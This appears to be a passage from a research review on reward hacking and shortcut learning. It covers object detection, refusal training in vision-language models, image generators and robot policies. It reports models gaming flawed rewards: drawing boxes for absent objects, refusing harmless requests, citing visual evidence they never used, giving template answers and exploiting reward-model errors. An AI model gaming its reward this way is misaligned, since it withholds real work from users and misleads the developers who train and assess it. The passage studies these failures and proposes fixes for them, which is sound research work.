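| MMBench (general visual questions) | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 26.3 | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |

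Training on reasoning alone lowered the score on LISA by 7.6 points but raised it by 6 points on MMBench and nearly 12 on VizWiz. Losses depend on what else a model learns. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, whose developers rewarded several abilities at once, scored close to its starting model on six perception and robustness benchmarks, while models trained mainly for reasoning generally scored below theirs.

Some of these changes may reflect answer format more than ability. Before training, a 3B model scored 6.2% on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing would do far better. Vision-R1 scored 0% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, although the model it came from scored 67.6%. The checker probably failed to parse Vision-R1's answers, since the model is unlikely to have lost the skill entirely. Answer format could also explain part of the drop on LISA, where the answer must be a region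 of the image.

Replay with equal weights was enough to restore the LISA score. Phan and colleagues gained another two points by adjusting the weight of each training objective according to how quickly and how unsteadily its loss was changing. Each weight is proportional to exp(s/5), where s combines these two signals. After about 100 steps, s differed by about 0.3 between objectives, so the largest weight was about 6% greater than the smallest. The weights could differ more at the start, so either those early adjustments had a lasting effect or some of the extra gain is variation between runs.

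## Checkers and reward models that can be satisfied by the wrong behaviour

In the geometry and video experiments, the reward was accurate about which answers were right but did not measure how the model had reached them. A reward can also favour behaviour that is wrong in itself, such as refusing a harmless request. Training then makes that behaviour more common, even in a model that reads the image correctly.

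### Boxes around absent objects

Object detection is a simple example because the flaw was in a standard scoring program. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to draw labelled boxes around the objects named in a prompt. Each prompt also named one to three objects from other pictures, so the model had to notice when one of the named objects was missing. The reward was mean average precision, which rises as the model finds more of the objects and draws fewer false boxes.

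The usual program for this measure skips any category that has no true box in the image. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cup, and the prompt asks for a dog, a cup and a bicycle. A box labelled "bicycle" falls in a skipped category, so it does not lower the reward. If the model is unsure whether there is a bicycle, drawing the box can only help. The model learned to draw boxes for everything in the prompt, often several times. Its outputs grew much longer, especially when training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

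The loophole closes when the program scores a whole test set at once, because every category then has a true box somewhere and false boxes count against the model. Shen and colleagues closed it during training by multiplying the reward by

min(1, number of true boxes / number of predicted boxes)

If there are two true boxes and the model predicts five, it keeps only 40% of the reward. The table gives average precision, out of 100, on part of the COCO photograph collection and on OVDEval, a harder detection benchmark.

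| Training | COCO subset | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| GRPO, original reward | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| GRPO, reward with box penalty | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training on the original reward left the model worse than before, so this case meets even the strict definition of reward hacking.

The penalty depends on the number of boxes, regardless of which ones are wrong, and it seems to make models cautious. For a 32B version, the share of boxes that were correct rose from 57% to 74%, while the share of objects found rose only from 48% to 49%. The 3B model also got worse at finding objects described by their position, with its score on that part of OVDEval falling from 47.9 to 42.9.

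### Refusals, invented evidence and templates

Yao and colleagues studied the same problem with rewards they wrote themselves. Besides charts, they used questions about images, some harmless, which a model should answer, and some risky, which it should refuse. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on example responses, then trained them with GRPO on one of three rewards.

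The outcome-only reward scores a response by its form and ignores its content. A refusal earns 3 points on a risky question and loses 1.5 on a harmless one. Any other response loses 3 points on a risky question and earns 1.5 on a harmless one. Small adjustments then subtract 0.01 per word, penalise repetition, and add 0.1 for responses of more than five words.

This reward favours correct decisions, but it also encourages an unsure model to refuse too often. If a question has probability p of being risky, refusing earns an average of 3p − 1.5(1 − p) and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever p is above one third. In the training set, 234 of the 649 questions (36%) were risky. Refusing all of them would therefore earn slightly more than answering all of them (0.12 points per question against −0.12), although perfectly separating the risky questions from the rest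 would earn 2.04.

The reward also favours empty answers. A vague ten-word reply to a harmless question earns 1.5 points after the adjustments, while a careful 100-word reply earns 0.6.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. A refusal shares few words with a helpful answer, so refusing a harmless question earns few of these points. The evidence-aware reward adds a check on whether the response mentions things in the image.

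Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, which can occur together. The model may refuse harmless requests, mention visual evidence it has not really used, or give the same template response whatever the input. To measure how often this happens, they used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge each response given the image, the question, its risk label and a reference answer. The reward hacking rate is the percentage of responses that the judge classified as hacking.

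| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, keyword check | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, perhaps because they were better at distinguishing risky questions from harmless ones and so had less reason to refuse when unsure.

The hacking rate understates the harm. The judge also scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a 0–10 scale. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses scored lower than before. Since the judge classified only 18.3% as hacking, at least 36.6% got worse without counting as hacking. Shorter and vaguer answers could explain this. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% of the 32B model's responses got worse, even though the average score rose by 0.22.

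Some training runs also included borderline questions. The outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing these and 0.5 for answering them, but the judge's reference responses answer the question and add a short safety note, so the reward and the reference conflict by design. When both training and test included borderline questions, the 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

Yao and colleagues attribute this rise to the reward, not the difficulty of the questions. But under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering borderline questions, the hacking rate rose almost as much, from 25.5% to 30.6%. Borderline questions are probably also harder for the model to answer or for the judge to assess.

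### Newly rewarded failures

The hacking rate includes failures that may predate reinforcement learning, so Yao and colleagues propose the newly rewarded failure rate. It covers only the questions on which the trained model earns a higher training reward than the fine-tuned model it started from, and measures the share of the trained model's responses to those questions that the judge classifies as hacking.

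For example, suppose the trained model earns a higher reward than before on 40 of 100 questions, and the judge classifies 20 of those 40 responses as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. If the judge also classifies 12 of the other 60 responses as hacking, the overall hacking rate is 32%. Hacking is then more common among responses whose reward rose (50%) than among the rest (20%).

The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, though the gap was smaller with the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures.

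The measure alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a failure. A refusal that gets 20 words shorter earns 0.2 points more and counts as newly rewarded, even though the earlier response was also a refusal. In the example, if the fine-tuned model had already failed on 15 of the 20 questions, only five failures would be new. Having the judge classify both responses would show which failures are new. The fall in average score under the outcome-only reward, by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model, is better evidence that training did harm.

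### Checking for visual evidence

The evidence-aware reward was meant to improve grounding, but it led to a higher hacking rate than the answer-aware reward at all four model sizes. Before training, another Qwen model had listed the visible things in each image, 19 on average. The reward added points for mentioning listed items and subtracted points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

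The bonus grows with the square root of the share of the list that a response covers. With a list of 20 items, mentioning one earns 0.17 points, mentioning four earns 0.34 and mentioning all 20 earns 0.75. A model can earn these points by naming likely objects without using them to answer the question. The penalty can also lower the score for a true statement. If the image shows a stapler that is missing from both the list and the reference, a response that correctly mentions it loses points.

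The increases were small, between 2.2 and 3.4 points, or 7 to 11 responses out of 320. Any one of them could be due to chance. All four changes went in the same direction, which is more convincing, but the models answered the same questions, so the results are not independent.

For charts, Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to check whether the response's main claims were grounded, partly grounded or not grounded in the image. Adding this check to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable.

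This is plausible, but the comparison changes the task along with the checker. Keywords might work better on charts, where the relevant evidence is often an exact label or number. The model that checked evidence during training also judged the evaluation, so the chart model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. A fairer experiment would use both checkers on both tasks and a different judge, preferably human, for the final evaluation.

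The safety results also depend heavily on one family of models. Qwen models assigned the risk labels, wrote the reference answers, and produced and judged the responses. Any blind spot they share will not show up in the hacking rate.

### How the algorithm affects hacking

Yao and colleagues compared training algorithms using a deliberately bad reward. It gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Long responses lose further points.

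Suppose one of eight responses uses the exact refusal sentence and earns 5, while the others earn −1. RLOO compares each response with the average of the other seven, so the refusal gets a value of +6. With GRPO, it gets only +2.65. Yao and colleagues suggest that dividing by the standard deviation, here 1.98, protects GRPO by shrinking extreme rewards. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 67% to 68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate was 67% at 2 billion parameters but only 46% at 8 billion.

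GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward in the 2B runs, so some of its apparent robustness may just mean that it had learned less of this reward by the end of training. It might also learn a good reward more slowly. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would separate robustness from slow learning.

### What image generators learn to produce

A written prompt has no single correct picture, so developers often use a learned reward model to score an image generator's output. HPS, for example, is a version of CLIP trained to predict which images people prefer. Other rewards measure how well the image matches the prompt. Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are there, and ORM judges the overall match.

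Reinforcement learning works as it does for text, except that the model generates several images per prompt instead of several answers. Other methods use the reward model's gradient, which shows which small changes to an image would raise its score.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on these rewards. With HPS, the model produced bright, over-saturated colours and less accurate objects. With Grounding DINO and ORM, it produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects, and scores for visual appeal fell. With every reward, some images had structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

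The reward models did little to discourage these faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound and one faulty image for the same prompt. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. These ties are unsurprising because a distorted object, such as a warped racket, can still be recognisable.

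### A reward for avoiding artifacts

Hong and colleagues added a reward model that looks specifically for such faults, called ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and calculates

score = P(no) / [ P(yes) + P(no) ]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.25.

The researchers improved the model's instruction using about 200 labelled images, without training its weights. In each round, a language model looked at images that the model got wrong with the current instruction, worked out what the instruction might be missing and rewrote it. The best versions went on to the next round. One final version mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

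ArtifactReward scored 80% on the pairs, with ties counted as half correct, while the best existing reward model scored 68%. The comparison probably favours ArtifactReward somewhat, because Hong and colleagues tuned its instruction to detect this kind of fault.

The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images. Higher is better.

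| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

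HPS made images more appealing but less realistic. Adding Grounding DINO restored the lost realism and improved the other two ratings, but the images still had unnatural colours and structural faults because neither reward measures realism well. Adding ArtifactReward further improved realism but made the images somewhat less appealing when HPS was also used, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

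With the 1-billion-parameter model, HPS raised all three ratings, including realism (from 0.36 to 0.45). A flawed reward can therefore improve a weak generator even while encouraging artifacts.

The benefit of ArtifactReward was also less clear on a second benchmark, LMM4LMM. Adding it to HPS and Grounding DINO raised the 1B model's perceived-quality score only from 0.448 to 0.449. ArtifactReward is an imperfect proxy, since a generator could probably get a higher reward by making simpler pictures with fewer details to get wrong.

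### Why adding rewards together is not enough

When developers add several scores together, a generator can concentrate on whichever one is easiest to raise. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this with Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo and four reward models. CLIP and ICT measure how well image and text match, while HPS and HP measure human preference.

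Training the generator on CLIP's score alone for 400 steps raised CLIP's score by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, but lowered HPS's by 2.8% and HP's by 4.4%. Training on a weighted sum of all four scores also gave uneven results. With one weighting, the trained model beat the original model's HPS score on 86% of images but its CLIP score on only 47%. HPS also dominated the combined training in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

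Averages can hide these trade-offs, so Ba and colleagues also measured how often an image improved on all four scores at once. With that mixture, 13.4% of images did. If each score rose half the time, independently of the others, all four would rise together 6.25% of the time, so the mixture did better than chance but not by much. Training on HP alone did as well, at 13.7%.

Ba and colleagues give two reasons why weighted sums fail. Some reward models are simply poor at predicting human choices. On pairs of images that people had compared, CLIP was right 60% of the time and HPS 73%, compared with 88% for both ICT and HP. The other reason is that some prompts allow higher scores than others, whereas the usual training loss has the form

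loss = C − (weighted sum of scores)

with the same target C for every prompt.

The value of C cannot cause the problem, because a constant has no effect on the gradient. The problem arises because this loss always rewards a higher score. Once an image is about as good as its prompt allows, exploiting the reward model's mistakes may be the easiest way to raise the score further.

Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and the researchers keep those that no other image matches or beats on every score. Training then moves the scores of weaker images toward those of this group. The researchers also use GPT-4o to check for early signs of visual collapse, so they can remove the reward model responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator. In a later phase, they train the generator only on the remaining,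 stronger reward models and search for better targets during training.

This raised the share of images that improved on all four scores to 17.1%. Human evaluators preferred its images to the original generator's 76% of the time, to the weighted mixture's 80% of the time, and to those from training on HP alone 61% of the time. The narrower win over training on HP alone suggests that much of the benefit came from relying on better reward models.

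### When small differences become large

GRPO adds another difficulty in image training because it gives small score differences as much weight as large ones. Suppose four images score 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313. GRPO assigns them values of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four images with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would get the same values. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the same step that shrank an extreme reward in the refusal experiment.

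When images are equally good, the small differences in their scores mostly reflect errors in the reward model, but GRPO still turns them into full-sized updates. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusory advantage. Random errors tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent bias towards slightly brighter images does not, so training keeps reinforcing it.

When FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, was trained with HPSv2, a reward model that scores images one at a time, image quality collapsed at around step 160 into severe over-saturation while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, which also scores images one at a time, the images gradually became unnaturally dark.

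Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, makes eight images for each prompt and asks a model to choose the better image in every pair. The reward for image i is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of other images that i beats) / (number of other images)

GRPO then uses the win rates instead of scores. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more stable because they spread out between 0 and 1. But GRPO divides by the spread again, which cancels this effect. In the four-image example, normalising the win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 gives the same four values as before.

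Win rates limit the influence of an outlier. If one of eight images scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its value is close to 2.65 with ordinary scores but 1.53 with win rates. This reduces the gain from exploiting the reward model to get an extreme score.

To test the effect of win rates alone, the researchers converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates and kept the reward model the same. The drift toward dark images was much weaker. The next table compares the methods. UniGenBench and GenEval test whether images follow the prompt, while ImageReward and the aesthetic score are learned measures of quality that were not used in training.

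| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Most of Pref-GRPO's gain on UniGenBench came from using a model that compares images directly. Switching from scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to the comparison model added another 5.1. The method also appears to tolerate some mistakes by that model, since the score fell only to 67.9 when the researchers randomly reversed 10% of its choices. The comparisons slow training by raising the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

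ImageReward and the aesthetic score both rose for the generator trained on HPSv2, even though its images were over-saturated and followed prompts less well. Reward models trained on similar human choices may all score vivid colours highly, so using one to check another can miss the problem.

Pairwise comparison does not remove such a bias either. If the comparison model prefers darker images, the darkest image in each group still wins every comparison, and the generator's images can keep getting darker. Wang and colleagues did not see this drift in their runs, but a longer run, or one with a deliberately biased comparison model, would be a stronger test.

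## Robots and computer-use agents that learn the environment's accidents

Robots can learn shortcuts even without a faulty reward, because most learn by copying people. A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and collect demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Each moment of a recording supplies the images v, the instruction ℓ and the movement a that the person chose. Training makes the policy π(a | v, ℓ) match the recorded movements more closely. The proxy is therefore agreement with the demonstrator, which a policy can achieve without using all the information the demonstrator used.

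### Scenes that give away the task

Demonstrators often set up a scene and repeat one task in it many times. If a cabinet appears only in recordings of someone opening it, a policy p(a | v) that never reads the instruction fits the data as well as one that does. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known. I(ℓ; a | v) is the information the instruction adds about the movement once the images are known. If each scene appears with only one task, both are zero, and reading the instruction does not help the policy fit the data.

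Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions to see how much the instructions mattered. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, a difference this small could be due to chance. They repeated the comparison on the four parts of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks.

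| Part of LIBERO | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene has only one task. In Goal, ten tasks share the same arrangement of objects, so a policy that always performed the same task would succeed about 10% of the time.

The 97.4% on Goal shows that ordinary training teaches a policy to use instructions when the demonstrations require it. For the other parts, the comparison shows that the instructions were unnecessary, but not that the ordinary policy ignored them, because the policy without instructions was a separate model.

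The same caution applies to a third comparison, which used two large collections of real-robot recordings. The policy without instructions ended training with a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary policy. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but a loss about 60% higher suggests that the instructions carried real information. When they tested both policies in the SimplerEnv simulator, the one without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary one succeeded 55.2% of the time.

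### Movements that reveal the instruction

The remedy in LangForce starts from Bayes' rule:

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much more likely the instruction makes a movement, and the right side measures how much the movement helps an observer guess the instruction. If a scene has two equally common tasks and a reach toward the drawer identifies the task, the right side is log 1 − log 0.5, or 0.69. If the scene has only one task, the value is zero whatever the policy does.

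To estimate these quantities, Lian and colleagues added 64 special tokens to the input and passed only their vectors to the part of the policy that generates movements. A token can use only what comes before it. The special tokens therefore combine images and instruction when they follow the instruction, and carry only the images when they come before it. Training uses both orders, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on how well each predicts the movement. It also raises

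0.1 × [ log p(ℓ | v, h) − log p(ℓ | v) ]

where h is the set of vectors from the image-only order and the second logarithm counts as a constant during each update.

This last term does not match the derivation very well, and it is doubtful that it discourages the visual shortcut in the way Lian and colleagues intend. The model computes h from the images, so h cannot contain anything about the instruction that the images lack. With the second logarithm held constant, the term in effect trains the model to predict the instruction from the scene. This may still help the model keep its language ability. In one example, the ordinary policy answered a mathematics question with gibberish, while the LangForce version solved it.

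LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, with the special tokens alone accounting for 2.3 points of the gain, and on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%. Lian and colleagues also tested it on a real Franka robot arm, where it picked up the requested vegetable and put it in place in 97 of 120 trials, against 71 for the ordinary policy. With a block of a colour absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, against 2. Both tests on the arm involved only picking things up and putting them down.

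The method needs no new demonstrations and adds no computation when the robot runs, though training must process both token orders. It is still limited by the data. Lian and colleagues consider recording several tasks in the same scene the more fundamental solution, but re-collecting existing datasets that way would be expensive.

### Success that depends on the usual setup

The standard LIBERO test reuses the instructions, objects and backgrounds from training and moves the objects only slightly. A policy that has memorised where things are can therefore score above 90%. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies after changing one aspect of the setup at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for five of them.

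| Policy | Original setup | Camera moved | Different starting position of the arm | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

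Fei and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. That describes π0 well, but OpenVLA-OFT stayed above 30% in every test. Some of the changes were also more than modest, such as doubling the camera's distance or moving it as much as 75 degrees around the scene. A policy trained on only one viewpoint may be unable to relate a new view to the arm's movements. This is a lack of robustness, but not necessarily reliance on a shortcut.

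Moving the target object gives clearer evidence of a shortcut. Several policies performed well when Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but their success rates fell sharply when the target was in a new place. They seem to have learned where the target usually stands. They did use the camera images, since blacking out every camera brought success close to zero. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time, using the camera on the robot's wrist.

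More varied demonstrations reduced some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered setups. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% after camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from new starting positions. The same automated process produced the training and test alterations, so the policy may be less reliable after other kinds of changes.

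When two changes were combined, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate tended to fall further than it would if their effects were independent. For example, if a camera change alone leaves 60% of the original success rate and image noise alone leaves 80%, independent effects would leave 48% when both are applied.

Fei and colleagues also conclude that policies largely ignore their instructions. When they changed the goal from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was also in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to go for the soup. On the Object part of LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one.

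But the ten policies lost an average of 25 points when the instructions were reworded, and a policy that ignored instructions would have lost nothing. The wording evidently affects what they do, even though it does not reliably direct them to the right object. With blank instructions, Fei and colleagues report a significant loss only on Long. However, the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions failed on Goal, where nothing in the scene indicates which of the ten tasks to do. The reason for the disagreement is unclear.

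In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a policy trained to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. It did so even when the instruction was "xxx". When they removed the bottle, the gripper reached for the bottle's usual place and closed on air. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

These are individual observations, not measured rates. No demonstration showed a robot standing still because the instruction was meaningless or the object was missing, so the training data contained no correct response to these cases. A policy that has seen only one task in a scene has learned little else to do there.

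Moving the object is a fairer test because the task is still possible. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the object was moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator. The newer π0.5 sometimes succeeded at displacements of up to about 0.4 units. Even after small shifts, the arm tended to move toward the object's original position.

### Gripping an object and choosing the right one

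A robot that fails to pick up the requested object may have chosen the wrong one or fumbled the right one. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tried to separate these failures in simulation. They put five objects on a table and told the policy which one to grasp. Besides success, they recorded whether the gripper ever grasped any object and whether it ended within 5 cm of the requested one.

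The experiments varied how far each object could be from its usual place, from within a 4 by 6 cm region to anywhere on a 35 by 50 cm surface. In another experiment, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two at test, so the policy had seen every object and every region, but not those combinations. The figures are percentages of 100 trials.

| Policy | Placement | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Ended near the requested object |
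|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Medium regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | Large regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5 | Large regions | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | Anywhere | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| SmolVLA | Small regions, familiar combinations | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Small regions, new combinations | 0 | 31 | 2 |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that grasping is more robust than instruction following. The last two rows support this. With new combinations, SmolVLA still grasped something in 31 trials, but never the requested object, and it ended near that object only twice. It had apparently learned to connect each object's name with a few places on the table.

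The results differ for medium and large regions. With large regions, SmolVLA ended near the requested object in every trial but grasped nothing in half of them, so it mostly failed at gripping. It could still have used the object's name to choose a region, because the regions kept the objects apart.

When objects could be anywhere, both abilities collapsed. SmolVLA grasped something in 12 trials and the right object in two, about what a random choice among five would give. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no meaningful difference. The programs that produced the demonstrations succeeded 85 to 98% of the time, so the task was possible, but those programs had the exact position of every object.

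### Changing what the demonstrations teach

Adding more demonstrations of the same kind does not remove a misleading pattern. *Perturbot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes three such patterns. The target usually fills the wrist camera's view, so a policy may reach for whatever is prominent there. If an object's name always appears with the same action, such as picking up a bowl, a policy told to push the bowl may pick it up instead. In successful demonstrations the arm always lifts after the gripper closes, so a policy may lift even when the gripper is empty.

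Perturbot changes the training data in three ways. It edits a distracting object into the wrist camera's view, away from the gripper's path, so that the recorded movement is still correct. It expands some instructions to specify the hand, the action and the exact object. It also adds pieces of random movement and failed attempts, labeled with what the robot actually does, such as moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

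Liu and colleagues tested the result on a real robot that had to put a named object in a named container. Every policy started from π0.5 and attempted the same 50 layouts once each. Two separate sets of 50 trials measured how often a policy went for a distracting object and how often it lifted the gripper after grasping nothing.

| Training | Success | Went for the distracting object | Lifted after an empty grasp |
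|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice the demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Edited wrist images only | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Detailed instructions only | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Random and failed movements only | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three changes | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary, wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |

The edited images mainly reduced distraction, and the added movements mainly reduced empty lifts, which suggests each change worked as intended. With fifty layouts, the margin of error is about 14 points around the 42% and 10 points around the 84%, so the overall improvement is well beyond what chance would explain. In simulation, when training used only tidy scenes and the test used cluttered ones, success rose from 46.0% to 58.2%.

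Removing the wrist camera produced the least distraction and the worst success, so resistance to a distraction can simply mean that the policy does not see it. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a score, GroundFscore, that requires a policy to ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. It uses counterfactual pairs, with a movement in place of an answer. Let R be the average size of the policy's response to a change that should not matter, relative to the size of the correct movement. Let S be the average share of the required adjustment that the policy makes after a change that should matter. With both limited to between 0 and 1,

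GroundFscore = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores the instruction has R = 0 because it never responds to irrelevant rewording, but its S is also 0, so its score is 0. A policy with S = 0.6 and R = 0.2 scores 0.69. Liu and colleagues calculate separate scores for vision, language and movement. Ordinary training gave 0.28 for vision, 0.24 for language and 0.19 for movement, while Perturbot gave 0.62, 0.57 and 0.53.

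The score also helped predict failures on the robot. Across 36 trained policies, its rank correlation with avoiding the three kinds of failure was 0.72, compared with 0.31 for task success. But many of those policies had learned from the same kinds of edits that the score uses, so policies from other teams would provide a more independent test.

Perturbot adds no overhead when the robot runs, but it requires a lot of preparation. Developers have to edit images so that the recorded movement is still correct, generate accurate descriptions, and collect, screen and label random and failed movements. Relabelling also cannot teach a robot to recover from an empty grasp if no recording shows a recovery.

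### Making a visual cue unreliable

Another remedy changes how the policy learns from the images without changing the demonstrations. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then swapped the angles at test. The shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the policy attempted the task usually paired with the camera angle instead of the task in the instruction.

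Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image vectors. Training improves the classifier as usual but reverses its gradient when updating the visual part of the policy, which therefore learns to make the classifier fail. The loss is L_action + w × L_task, where w sets the strength of the scrubbing.

The name is slightly misleading because the cue remains, and a new classifier could still identify the task from the images after training. Gerigk and colleagues suggest that the visual signal for the task keeps changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide.

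| Policy | Training | Success, swapped angles | Shortcut rate | Success, original angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| π0 | Scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| π0.5 | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 45% |
| SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA | Scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 74% |

The method worked well for π0. For π0.5, it succeeded in two of three training runs, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. SmolVLA learned from the same demonstrations and never took the shortcut, so the data alone do not determine whether a policy will rely on a cue. Scrubbing still raised SmolVLA's success with swapped angles by 63 points, so it must have helped in some other way, possibly in part through the trainable layer that the method adds to the model's frozen visual system.

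Gerigk and colleagues also tested the method on a real two-armed ALOHA robot, which had to place a cup on its left or right. In training, the left side was always paired with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background. When the researchers swapped these cues, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success from 47.5% to 92.5%. A version with an older vision-language model went from 0% to 100%. The effects are large, but each figure comes from one trained policy and 40 trials.

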